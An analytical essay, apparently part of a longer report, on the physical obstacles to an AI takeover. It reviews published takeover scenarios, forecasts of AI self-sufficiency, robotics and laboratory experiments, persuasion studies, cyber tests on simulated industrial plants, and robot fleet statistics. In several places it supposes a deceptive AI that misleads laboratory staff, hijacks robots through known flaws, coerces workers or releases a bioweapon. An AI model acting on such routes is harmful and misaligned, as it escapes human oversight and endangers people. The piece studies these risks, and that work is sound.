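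The Rotterdam figure shows how few people an attacker may have to kill, but it doesn't account for the force behind the threat. The Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in the country and could bomb the next city the following day. An AI seeking the same result would need a comparable way to repeat its threat, and soldiers, police or machines to enforce its orders. The Observatory suggests that an AI could manipulate what people believe, or steal money and hire whoever it needed, but admits this is speculative. It assumes in its reply that an AI gets control, but says little about how.

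RAND's study addresses whether an AI could kill everyone while people were still free to hide and fight back. The Observatory considers whether extinction could follow after people had lost that freedom. Both can be right. The evidence on dispersal gives good reason to doubt that a sudden attack would kill everyone, but it is almost irrelevant to whether people would keep control. Five hundred million survivors might be enough to rebuild civilisation if the AI had stopped working, but they might have no say in their future while it was still running.

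The Observatory also objects that RAND had no reason to assume an advanced AI would limit itself to three means. It points out that the full report expresses more concern than Vermeer's article. The report treats two of the ways an AI might get nuclear weapons used as serious risks, even though some people would survive: deceiving the people who can order a launch, and taking control itself.

RAND researchers disagree about how dangerous AI is. The Debrief reports that two of them, Boudreaux and Alstott, think AI threatens humanity's future. Boudreaux's definition of existential risk includes a world where people are alive but no longer do anything meaningful. Their colleague Geist is unsure how large the risk is, and says today's nuclear weapons probably could not cause extinction.

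### What the machines need from people

In any scenario where people die early, the AI would need RAND's fourth capability, carrying on without human maintainers. An ordinary power grid would start to fail within days of losing its workforce. Automatic controls do most of the minute-by-minute balancing of supply and demand, but people bring fuel, clear fallen trees from lines and restart power stations after faults. A data centre's backup generators typically have enough fuel for a few days at most. Coal stations may have several weeks' supply in the yard, but people have to maintain the equipment that moves it. Dams and solar panels can run for longer without attention.

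Over a year or two, more things break. Pumps and fans in the cooling systems wear out, storms bring down power lines, and processors and memory fail. Nuclear stations have to shut down to refuel, usually every 18 to 24 months. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, pointed out in an article on AI takeover that few if any robots could fix overhead power lines or underground cables, or replace failing servers.

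Over a decade or so, repairs are no longer enough, and the AI has to replace its chips. That takes working chip plants, which need specialist engineers, steady supplies of very pure gases and chemicals, and spare parts from companies in several countries. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, traces the supply chain back to the few mines that produce quartz pure enough for the industry.

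An AI that killed its workforce before it could do this work would therefore stop running, in most places within days or weeks. One that had prepared could last longer, perhaps at a site with its own dam, a few robots and a store of spare parts. If 5% of its processors failed each year and it couldn't make new ones, 60% would still work after ten years and 36% after twenty. Cotra notes that an AI could also make itself smaller or more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. But it would have to rebuild a chip industry before too many processors failed, using whatever it had saved, with no customers, no suppliers and very few robots.

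Most writers who expect a takeover accept this argument and assume a more patient AI. It could keep people working. A technician can repair a transformer without knowing or caring that an AI now makes the decisions. According to Cotra, AI systems might hold firm control of the world while still relying on people for essential physical tasks. People could still strike, but they would have to organise while the AI read their messages and paid their wages. Alternatively, the AI could wait until robots had taken over the work, which many companies are already trying to achieve. Either reply defeats the claim that an AI could never dominate people because it needs them. But for everyone to die soon after the first dangerous system appears, that system would still have to find some way to make its own machines very quickly.

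### How long until they can manage alone

Cotra counts AI systems as self-sufficient only if they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died, finding new materials and sources of power as old ones ran out. She thinks AI might reach this point within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss their estimates of when AI could manage without humans. Lee gives less than a 10% chance that this happens within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots do little useful work mainly because their software is poor, which AI progress could fix quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough. Robots can dance but have trouble picking up something fragile, because their hands lack the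 touch sensors and fine control of a human hand. He is even more concerned about durability. A human body can work for 30 years and heals when cut, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two per charge and need repairs after a few days.

He draws this lesson partly from Starship, a company whose delivery robots are little more than boxes on wheels. They seemed to work well when he saw them six years earlier, and he wrote that they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere, and he can't say exactly why. Once somebody has a robot that matches a person, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million to a billion affordable, easily repaired ones.

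Lack of knowledge could be a further obstacle. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because much of what the workers know isn't in any textbook. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI systems on these tasks before then, since chips are in such demand, and that more capable systems will be better at working things out by trial and error. Lee is less sure that this training would be profitable, because the routine work in a chip plant is probably automated already, which leaves people to deal with the unusual faults.

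The two roughly agree that tens of millions of people now do the work that keeps AI running, though this is a guess. If the figure were 30 million, about 7.5 million robots as capable as a person and working around the clock could replace them, and the world might have 5 million humanoids by the end of 2030. The number of robots may therefore not be the main obstacle. It seems much more doubtful that they could do the work and would be in the right places.

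Cotra thinks it matters a great deal for a takeover whether an AI still needs a million people or a thousand. A million workers are hard to coerce and impossible to keep quiet, while a thousand could be volunteers or prisoners. She finds it plausible that millions of robots could one day need only thousands of people to support them. Lee doesn't, because the jobs that robots can't do are scattered around the world. If some material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do the last 1% of the job that robots can't.

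In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, her newsletter, Cotra sets out weaker and stronger milestones. Machines reach "adequacy" in an industry when they can produce something, however slowly and badly, with no people at all. They reach "parity" when losing the machines would slow the industry more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when people only get in the way. She expects AI to reach adequacy first in AI research, within a couple of years. She expects adequacy in the chips, power and mining that AI depends on to take longer and require robots.

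An AI trying to survive alone would need to get somewhat past adequacy, because it must replace equipment faster than the equipment wears out. In the invented one-industry economy used earlier, materials took 50 cents of each dollar of output, and replacing worn-out equipment took 7 cents. If losing all the people cut output to a share *s* of its old level, the economy would have 0.50*s* dollars left after paying for materials, and it would survive as long as

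0.50*s* > 0.07, or *s* > 0.14.

So it could lose up to 86% of its output and still keep going. An AI with no people to feed could stay within that limit even if it ran its factories badly. But a real economy has hundreds of industries, and a good average doesn't help if one that the others depend on stops completely. Lee's miner in Chile is therefore a better objection than the general clumsiness of robots.

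### Written takeovers compared

Several writers have described a takeover from beginning to end. Kokotajlo and several colleagues published the most detailed account, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. They say they aimed for predictive accuracy while depicting only one of many possible futures. In the version that ends badly, the United States uses a deceptive AI to industrialise quickly because it is racing China. According to the scenario's summary, the AI kills everyone with a biological weapon only after people have built enough robots for it.

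*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also tells such a story, but warns that real events would differ. Its AI escapes from the company that made it and uses money and human helpers to act. It needs people to keep the power on, so it doesn't begin by killing them all. It releases an engineered disease that leaves the survivors dependent on AI for treatment and on robots for labour. Molecular machines arrive near the end, whereas in Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario the AI relies on them for almost everything.

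| Scenario | Means used | Time needed | Dependence on people | First visible sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky (2022) | Molecular machines | Unstated, but short | A few helpers who don't know what they are making | Everyone dies |
| Cold Takes (2022) | Huge numbers of AI copies, human allies, hacking, weapons made at protected sites | Unstated; long enough to acquire property and factories | High at first, then falling | Scattered misbehaviour, then a site that plainly wants autonomy |
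| *AI 2027* (2025) | Political influence, robots, a biological weapon | About two and a half years after superintelligence | Government and industry build the robots willingly | Rapid construction that people welcome |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | Money, helpers, a disease, robots, then molecular machines | Several stages, with no firm dates | People run the infrastructure until robots can | A pandemic that people don't blame on AI |

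Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario is the only one of the four in which the AI hardly needs people. In the others, the AI gets most of its physical reach from people who don't realize they are helping it take over. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* reports one expert's view that *AI 2027* and the book both describe quick "rogue AI" events, in contrast to gradual disempowerment. This fits the ending of *AI 2027*, but people first spend years installing the machines that make that ending possible.

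This answers an objection that Lee raised to Karnofsky's version. In a comment on Understanding AI, Lee asked what an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers would do if it wanted to build an army. A large factory would need permits, and local officials would want to meet whoever ran it. The workers would realise what they were making, and some would report it. A remote island would need a port and an airport first, and the US government would notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could make small arms but not the heavy equipment needed for a global war.

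Karnofsky's AI could get around some of this by having human allies buy the property, or by making a deal with a government, and he thinks people might hesitate to attack a well-armed site, as they do with some small countries today. Lee's objection is still strong against any secret build-up on that scale, but it doesn't apply when a government has ordered the factories. In *AI 2027*, the permits, workers and money come from people who want to win a race, and they trust the AI more with each week that passes without obvious treachery.

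The scenario is weaker on speed and defence. By 2030 the AI covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels in about three months. In the models discussed in the last section, the first doublings of an economy would probably take a year or more each, so growth would have to accelerate greatly in a short time. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the biological attack is far from certain to work, and that the scenario gives only one side the powers of advanced AI. A world that could build factories so fast could presumably also build better disease monitoring and air filtration. But in the scenario, the AI that people would rely on to run those defences is the one attacking them. Buterin's objection is much stronger if defenders have AI systems that don't share the attacker's aims.

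A 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, moves Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, which is still later than in the scenario. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo named physical embodiment as the main bottleneck once AI in data centres matches people, so robots could take much longer even if the update is right about software.

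In most of these scenarios the AI stays hidden until it is ready, but not in Robot Insurgency, an exercise RAND has run. Participants play the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. They first face a cyberattack that nobody can attribute, and learn only later that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out. A government that suspected a foreign rival might respond by giving its own AI systems more power.

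### What forecasters disagree about

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records on earlier questions) estimated various risks. The median superforecaster gave a 2.1% chance that, by 2100, AI would cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and a 0.38% chance that it would cause extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The median AI expert gave 12% and 3%. Some participants with low estimates mentioned the logistics of killing everyone.

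Dividing the median forecast for extinction by the median for catastrophe is rough, but it suggests that superforecasters gave extinction about an 18% chance if AI caused a catastrophe on that scale, and the experts gave it 25%. Both groups therefore thought a catastrophe would probably leave survivors. Their estimates of that risk differed only slightly, while their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe differed almost sixfold. Dispersal lowers both groups' estimates of extinction but explains little of their disagreement.

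The Institute later brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find out why they disagreed. Weeks of reading and discussion changed neither side's views much. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 ended at 20%, and the sceptics' at 0.12%. But when the Institute asked more broadly about very bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years, including a severe fall in human wellbeing, the medians were 40% and 30%. The sceptics mostly seem to have expected such changes to come slowly. Physical obstacles that only cause delay would fit that view well. If the sceptics are right, such obstacles give people time but don't remove the risk.

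Both exercises are a few years old, and AI has improved faster since then than many participants expected. Neither gives a direct estimate of how hard it would be for an AI to do without people.

### How far to trust a scenario

Failing to find a way to kill everyone is evidence that none exists, and the better the search, the stronger the evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that a workable route exists, and that a team like RAND's would find it half the time if it does. If the team finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.2 / 0.8, or 25%. If the team would find it only one time in ten, the chance falls to 0.36 / 0.96, or 37.5%. RAND's three researchers studied three familiar dangers, which is a small search compared with what a very capable AI could attempt, and they did find something.

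A detailed story has the opposite problem, because each added detail makes it easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly that way. An older column in Scientific American quotes Alan Winfield, a British professor of electrical engineering, who in 2014 listed the many conditions in a typical account of AI doom. The column argues that the apocalypse won't happen if any one of them fails. If a story has ten steps, each with an independent 80% chance of happening, the whole story has about an 11% chance.

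The steps are rarely independent, though, because a system good enough to get through one may be good enough to get through them all. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI becomes so capable that it passes each step 99% of the time, and otherwise it passes each step 72% of the time. The average for a single step is still about 80%, but the chance of passing all ten rises to about 30%. An AI may also have other routes if one is blocked. Multiplying the probabilities as if the steps were independent can therefore make a takeover look much less likely than it is. People can also overestimate the chance of a takeover when the story is told well.

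Some scenario writers don't try to estimate probabilities. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* chose its five scenarios partly to provoke thought, so that officials could test their policies against different futures. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) went through the routes people fear and reported that there is no scientific way to estimate the odds, and that today's systems are not thought to be capable of causing a loss of control.

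Scenarios can still show what is worth measuring. Cotra wants someone to map everything that goes into making and running AI, recording what people and machines do at each stage, and then to track how many people could disappear without disrupting the process. Much of that information already exists in company records and labour statistics. If the number of people still needed fell from tens of millions to a few hundred thousand, that would be a clearer warning than any scenario, and it would come while the remaining workers could still act on it.

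## Experiments with AI on physical tasks

Cotra and Lee disagreed about whether today's robots do so little useful work because of their software or their bodies. Experiments can partly settle this, and can also test other ways an AI might act on the world, such as advising people in a laboratory, breaking into the computers that run a plant, or persuading someone to do something.

### Robots in unfamiliar places

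Many developers now control robots with a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. It learns largely from recordings of people operating robots by remote control. To test whether it has learned a skill or only memorised a scene, researchers change the robot, the objects or the room.

Physical Intelligence, which develops AI for robots, reports one of the more impressive results in *π0.7* (2026). The company had recorded people folding laundry with a small two-armed robot, then tested its model on a pair of heavy industrial arms with imprecise grippers, for which it had no laundry recordings. The model folded t-shirts successfully 80% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Expert operators with an average of 375 hours of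 remote-control practice did about equally well when they first tried the task on the same arms.

A person using their own hands would almost never fail to fold a t-shirt. Skilled people controlling these robot arms did no better than the model, so much of the remaining gap probably comes from the arms. This supports Lee's view that robot bodies aren't good enough. However, the operators might have improved with practice, so the comparison doesn't show how much the arms could do.

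The model had more trouble with new jobs. When the company's only instruction was to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the model made some false starts and finished part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. After several rounds of coaching, the company trained a copy of the model to give those instructions, and the robot could then do the job without a person. In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain can*, a researcher named Shi recalls an early version of the experiment that succeeded 5% of the time. After half an hour of rewording the instructions, it succeeded 95% of the time. The robot could evidently do more than the first attempts suggested, but somebody had to watch it fail and work out why.

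The developer ran these tests itself. It also ran the tests behind the claim in the accompanying paper, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues), that the model follows varied instructions in kitchens and bedrooms it has never seen. Other groups have tested an earlier model from the company, π0.5, released in April 2025. *WLA³* (2026) compares π0.5 with a newer model on six jobs. The researchers trained both models on the same recordings of those jobs, then moved the objects and changed the lighting and the background. The newer model succeeded 81.9% of the time and π0.5 66.2%. The comparison measures how well a robot copes with changes to its surroundings, but because both models were trained on the six jobs, it doesn't measure whether a robot can do a job it hasn't been taught.

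Larger changes to the task or setting cause more failures. *APT* (2026) ran 110 real-world trials, starting with familiar objects, then moving to unfamiliar ones, and then to unfamiliar containers and surroundings. π0.5 did markedly worse as the tasks got harder, and it sometimes picked up the wrong object. According to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), a new camera angle or starting position usually reduces such models' performance more than new lighting or a new background. The six-job comparison included moved objects but not a moved camera.

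Some tests give much lower scores. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) describes a low-cost test that other laboratories can copy, and reports more than 800 runs of 90 seconds with seven models. A simple baseline called ACT succeeded in 18% of runs in familiar conditions and 8% in unfamiliar ones. More training data helps, but it hasn't solved the problem. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of robot recordings, about 50 years of full-time work for one person. The model averaged 57.4% on a demanding set of simulated household tasks, 10.8 percentage points above the previous best.

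Even the 81.9% rate is low for a robot working alone. If each job succeeds independently at that rate, the chance of completing ten in a row is about 14%. A robot that detects its mistakes and tries again could do much better, provided they haven't broken anything.

### Language models directing robots

A language model can also direct a robot without controlling each movement. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, using a small wheeled robot with a tray. The robot had no arms, so the tasks needed no manual skill. The model could drive, turn, take photographs, read a map and send messages. It had to deliver butter in an office, and the researchers also tested parts of that job separately. Each of six models tried every task five times. For comparison, three people who didn't know the building steered the same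 robot with the same tools.

| Task | Best model overall (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Average of six models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds butter | 40% | 43% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient has taken the butter | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Plan a route in several stages | 40% | 20% | 100% |
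| Do the whole delivery | 40% | 27% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 27% | 95% |

The best model's 40% comes from only 30 attempts, so its true rate could be between about 25% and 58%, still far below the human average. Claude Opus 4.1, made by Anthropic, had one of the better results, succeeding in 60% of the route-planning runs, but this was partly luck. It kept choosing points on the far side of walls until the robot drifted round a corner. One of the six models, which Google had trained specifically to reason about physical space, scored 27%, below Google's general model. In another test, a model drove towards some stairs to photograph them as a warning and went over the edge.

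All six models date from 2025. Two experiments at Anthropic give some idea of how quickly such results go out of date, although the tasks were different. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a day in August 2025 when eight employees, none of them robotics experts, tried to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. They worked in two teams of four, and only one team could use Claude. That team completed seven of eight tasks and the other completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball autonomously. Anthropic had also tested Claude Opus 4.1 on the tasks without human help, and it got stuck connecting to the robot.

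In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, it took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction, and approved the model's commands and each move to the next task. Claude couldn't get the robot to fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the start, but with too little control to bring it back. A researcher with more robotics experience programmed the robot to fetch, so the robot was physically capable of it.

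The tasks that Claude completed quickly were mostly software tasks, such as reading the robot's sensors and recognising a ball in an image. The manufacturer had already solved walking. This speed would help an AI that had just gained access to unfamiliar equipment, but it wouldn't make the equipment move faster. If a job needs 181 minutes of programming and then an hour of physical work, cutting the programming to ten minutes shortens the whole job from 241 minutes to 70. That is about three and a half times as fast, rather than 19 times.

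### Why dexterity lags behind planning

Sharrock and colleagues explain that companies often divide the work of controlling a robot between two models. A language model decides what to do next, and a vision-language-action model turns the decision into positions for the arm and gripper. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, used a language model for planning that was much smaller than the best ones available. Sharrock and colleagues take this as a sign that better planning wouldn't yet help much with jobs such as unloading a dishwasher, because poor control of the arm is what limits the robot.

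One reason is that robots have few examples to learn from. Language models learned from an enormous amount of text that people had already written for other purposes. Nobody had kept a similar record of the grips and joint angles that people use in everyday work, so robot companies have to create one. To get more from its data, Physical Intelligence also trains on videos of people and on its robots' failed attempts, which it labels as poor.

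Verbal instructions also leave out much of the detail needed to handle an object. Ai and colleagues point out that an instruction to open a fridge door doesn't specify how to grasp the handle. Their system therefore generates pictures of how the scene should look after the next step and gives the robot those pictures along with the instruction.

Physical control also leaves a model little time to respond. A software problem usually stays the same while a model spends a minute on it, but a beach ball keeps rolling. Larger models generally take longer to respond, so developers use smaller ones for fast corrections. Physical mistakes, such as dropping a glass, are also harder to undo than mistakes in code, which a programmer can reverse by restoring an earlier version.

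The butter deliveries needed no hands, but the models still did badly because they lost track of where they were or didn't notice that somebody had left. This complicates the idea that AI already plans well and only lacks hands. The models plan much better when the situation is already written down, as it is in computer code.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

An AI without a body could still carry out physical tasks by instructing people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much AI helps people with laboratory work. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and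 the leading AI models of the time, with the filters that block dangerous biological questions switched off. The other half could use the internet but not AI.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so the trial found no sign that AI helped people complete all three. It did find signs that AI helped with parts of the work. On the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8% of those with AI succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

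After seeing the results, the researchers combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a moderate reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling, but they make a tenfold improvement very unlikely for novices using the AI models tested.

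The trial also had less statistical power than its designers intended. They had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. So although the main result is good evidence that AI didn't make the work easy, AI may still have helped.

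The AI models' scores on written tests suggested that they would help more than they did. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that AI is now up to 90% better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot laboratory experiments. But to use that help, a novice has to recognise that something is wrong, describe it, and tell a good answer from a bad one. Four in ten of the people with AI never showed it a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what the hands should do. The AI also gave some bad advice, and on one task it often recommended the wrong materials.

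The staff supplied a fully equipped laboratory, materials and safety training. Participants did not have to buy anything, set up equipment or join the separate tasks into one continuous project. The work would be harder outside the trial, without these advantages. But it could be easier with newer models, more practice with AI, or a trained biologist in place of a novice, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that current AI could enable.

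### Laboratories that need fewer hands

In an automated laboratory, robots carry out the experiments instead of a novice. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting GPT-5 to such a laboratory. The model designed a set of reactions, received the measurements and used them to design the next set. The goal was to make a protein more cheaply, and the companies reported cutting the cost by 40% compared with the best earlier method. Ginkgo had built the laboratory, and people still prepared the ingredients and loaded and unloaded the machines.

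Having people do that work made sense because the experiment was about choosing reactions, but it limits what the result implies about an AI's ability to act on the physical world. The AI took over a research team's decisions, while the team's employer kept control of the supplies and the building. To run experiments its hosts would object to, an AI would have to hide them from the people who filled the machines or mislead those people about the purpose. Misleading them might not be very hard if the work looked like an ordinary order.

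### A simulated industrial plant

The AI Security Institute has also tested whether models can break into operational technology. One test simulates an attack on an industrial control system, and another simulates a 32-step intrusion into a company's office network. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the office intrusion in two of ten attempts but did not complete the industrial test, which no model had done by then.

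That apparently changed within weeks. According to Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, the institute announced on 13 May 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had completed the industrial simulation in about three out of ten attempts. The article marks its figures as unconfirmed, so they are weaker evidence than the earlier result.

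If the 30% figure is right, five independent attempts would give an attacker an 83% chance of at least one success. But real attempts aren't independent, because a failed one may alert the defenders. A simulation also ends when the attacker reaches the controls, so it can't show whether a pump would break, whether a mechanical safety valve would prevent damage, or how soon an operator would switch to manual control. Answering those questions requires evidence from real plants and attacks.

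### Does a donation show that people would work for an AI?

Persuasion experiments measure one part of an AI's influence over people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political statement, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included debating champions, who prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000.

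AI was more persuasive than every group of people. It moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters, and this advantage seems to come from writing more. The AI sent replies of almost 300 words in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters with extra coaching disappeared. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

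In the fourth experiment, participants could give any share of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional fundraisers. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more on average, and those who talked to a fundraiser gave 7 pence more. The AI was therefore about three times as effective, but the amounts were small. Across the 1,528 people who talked to it, the AI raised about £325 more than neutral chats would have.

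The effects also faded. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another chance to donate and detected no effect from either the AI or the fundraisers. In the opinion experiments, the opinions of people who talked to an AI had shifted by 12.9 points immediately afterwards, but by only 1.9 points five to ten months later.

We can't infer much about sustained physical work from these results. The donation took a few seconds, carried no risk, used money people had only just received, and went to a well-known charity. Someone who works for months has to keep deciding to come back, often while tired or uneasy about the job. If 5% of a group left every week, 7% would remain after a year. An AI would also have to reach people, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that it is hard to get unpaid people to talk for 14 minutes, the median conversation length in the first experiment.

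Persuasion might still matter a great deal for work that needs only one decision, such as opening a door, approving a payment or passing on a password, because the person doesn't have to stay persuaded for long. For longer work, an AI could pay people. Anthropic tried a small version of this in Project Vend, in which Claude ran a shop in the company's office and people did the physical work. They were helping with an experiment the company had approved, so their cooperation doesn't show what they would do for an AI acting against its owner's wishes.

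### Short tasks and human help

The experiments differ in subject, but in nearly all of them the AI worked for minutes at a time in a setting that people had prepared:

| Experiment | Length of the work | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Sharrock and colleagues | Up to 15 minutes for a whole delivery | A charged robot, a map, and the same starting position each time |
| Ilie and colleagues | About 12 minutes for five tasks | The robot, its connection to a laptop, and approval of commands |
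| Hong and colleagues | Eight weeks | The laboratory, its materials and all the manual work |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | A median of 10 minutes for a donation conversation | Paid participants and the money they could give |

Robots are beginning to handle longer tasks. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a form of memory that lets its robots handle tasks of more than ten minutes. That is still a small part of a shift at a power station, where it often helps to remember events from months earlier, such as a pump making the same noise last winter.

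Failures in these tests go out of date much faster than successes. Claude's failure to connect to a robot dog was out of date within a year. The biology trial was published six months after it ended, and by then its models were no longer the best available. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of the field, already lists a robot model called Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which is newer than any of the Gemini models in the butter deliveries. Claims that AI can't do a physical task therefore need recent evidence. Successes stay valid longer, but they may apply only to the robot, room and task that the researchers chose.

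How often a robot needs help may matter more for takeover than how often it succeeds. One customer of Physical Intelligence praises a newer model partly because it is less tiring for the "remote intervention team", the people who step in when a robot gets stuck. One person can look after at most 30 robots if each needs two minutes of help every hour, or 300 if each needs two minutes every ten hours. The last section's 7.5 million robots would need 250,000 helpers on duty at any time in the first case and 25,000 in the second. A success rate isn't enough to calculate the number of helpers, because a robot that fails one job in five may recover by itself or may need somebody to drive out with a spare part.

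## What the record shows: machines in service and attacks through computers

An AI that tried to act on the physical world today would have to use machines that companies and armies already own. What it could do with them would depend on whether it could command them remotely, how long they could run without people, and what they could lift or destroy.

### Robots in factories, shops and shows

About 5 million industrial robots were at work in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics, which represents the industry. At that rate the number doubles in eight years. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots during the year, 354,000 of them in China. Most robots do one narrow job. Of the new ones, 59% move parts or load other machines and 16% weld or solder, according to Yeni Şafak's *Global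 industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*.

The largest robot arms can lift more than two tonnes, but nearly all are bolted to the floor and reach only a few metres. Somebody who broke into a factory's network might stop the arms, spoil their products or injure a worker standing too close. Giving an arm a different job usually takes a new tool and different parts, which people have to bring. Fanuc, a Japanese robot maker, has said that parts of its factories can run for up to 30 days without staff, but few factories are set up to do this.

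Robots that move around are rarer. Companies bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, nearly half of them for transport and deliveries, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Only about 7,000 were full-size humanoids. Most uses of humanoids were specialised, and often a person had to operate the robot remotely.

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoids there are. The federation's 7,000 leaves out consumer and military robots and those under 140 centimetres tall. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives more than twice as many for the same year. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone, and Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports nearly 25,000,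 more than five times as many as a year earlier. Counterpoint's count for the first nine months passed 38,000, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

Few of these robots do work that an AI would need for a takeover. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that more than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, research or collecting training data. Manufacturing took 13% and warehouses 5%, together about 4,000 robots. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026) quotes Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, who told Reuters that carmakers were testing humanoid robots in "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" per company. In late 2026 most of the growth came from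 robots that greet or guide visitors in places such as theme parks and shops, and factory use was still at the trial stage.

Humanoid robots' endurance is improving, at least for simple work. Figure, an American humanoid maker, said in 2026 that several of its robots had sorted parcels for about 200 hours without operators stepping in, according to Kommersant's *IFR* (2026). This is the company's own claim, and it covers the whole group, so any one robot may have worked for much less time. The G1, a popular small humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, runs for about two hours on a charge and carries two or three kilograms in each arm.

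In September 2025 two security researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, disclosed a flaw that could give an attacker full control of several Unitree robots, including the G1. One compromised robot could pass the attack on to others within wireless range. A flaw like this could give an AI control of thousands of robots without building any, but they would be scattered across laboratories and showrooms, and their owners could switch them off or wait for the batteries to run down.

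### Cars and drones

Waymo, an American company, ran about 3,000 driverless cars in early 2026. In December 2025 it had recalled 3,067 cars because they sometimes drove past stopped school buses. It fixed the fault by sending them new software, so the owner can change how the whole fleet drives with one update.

Waymo's cars still depend on people. The company told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, or roughly one for every 43 cars. They advise cars in confusing situations but don't steer them. When a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars sent requests for help at once that some blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended its service. Other staff clean, charge and repair the cars.

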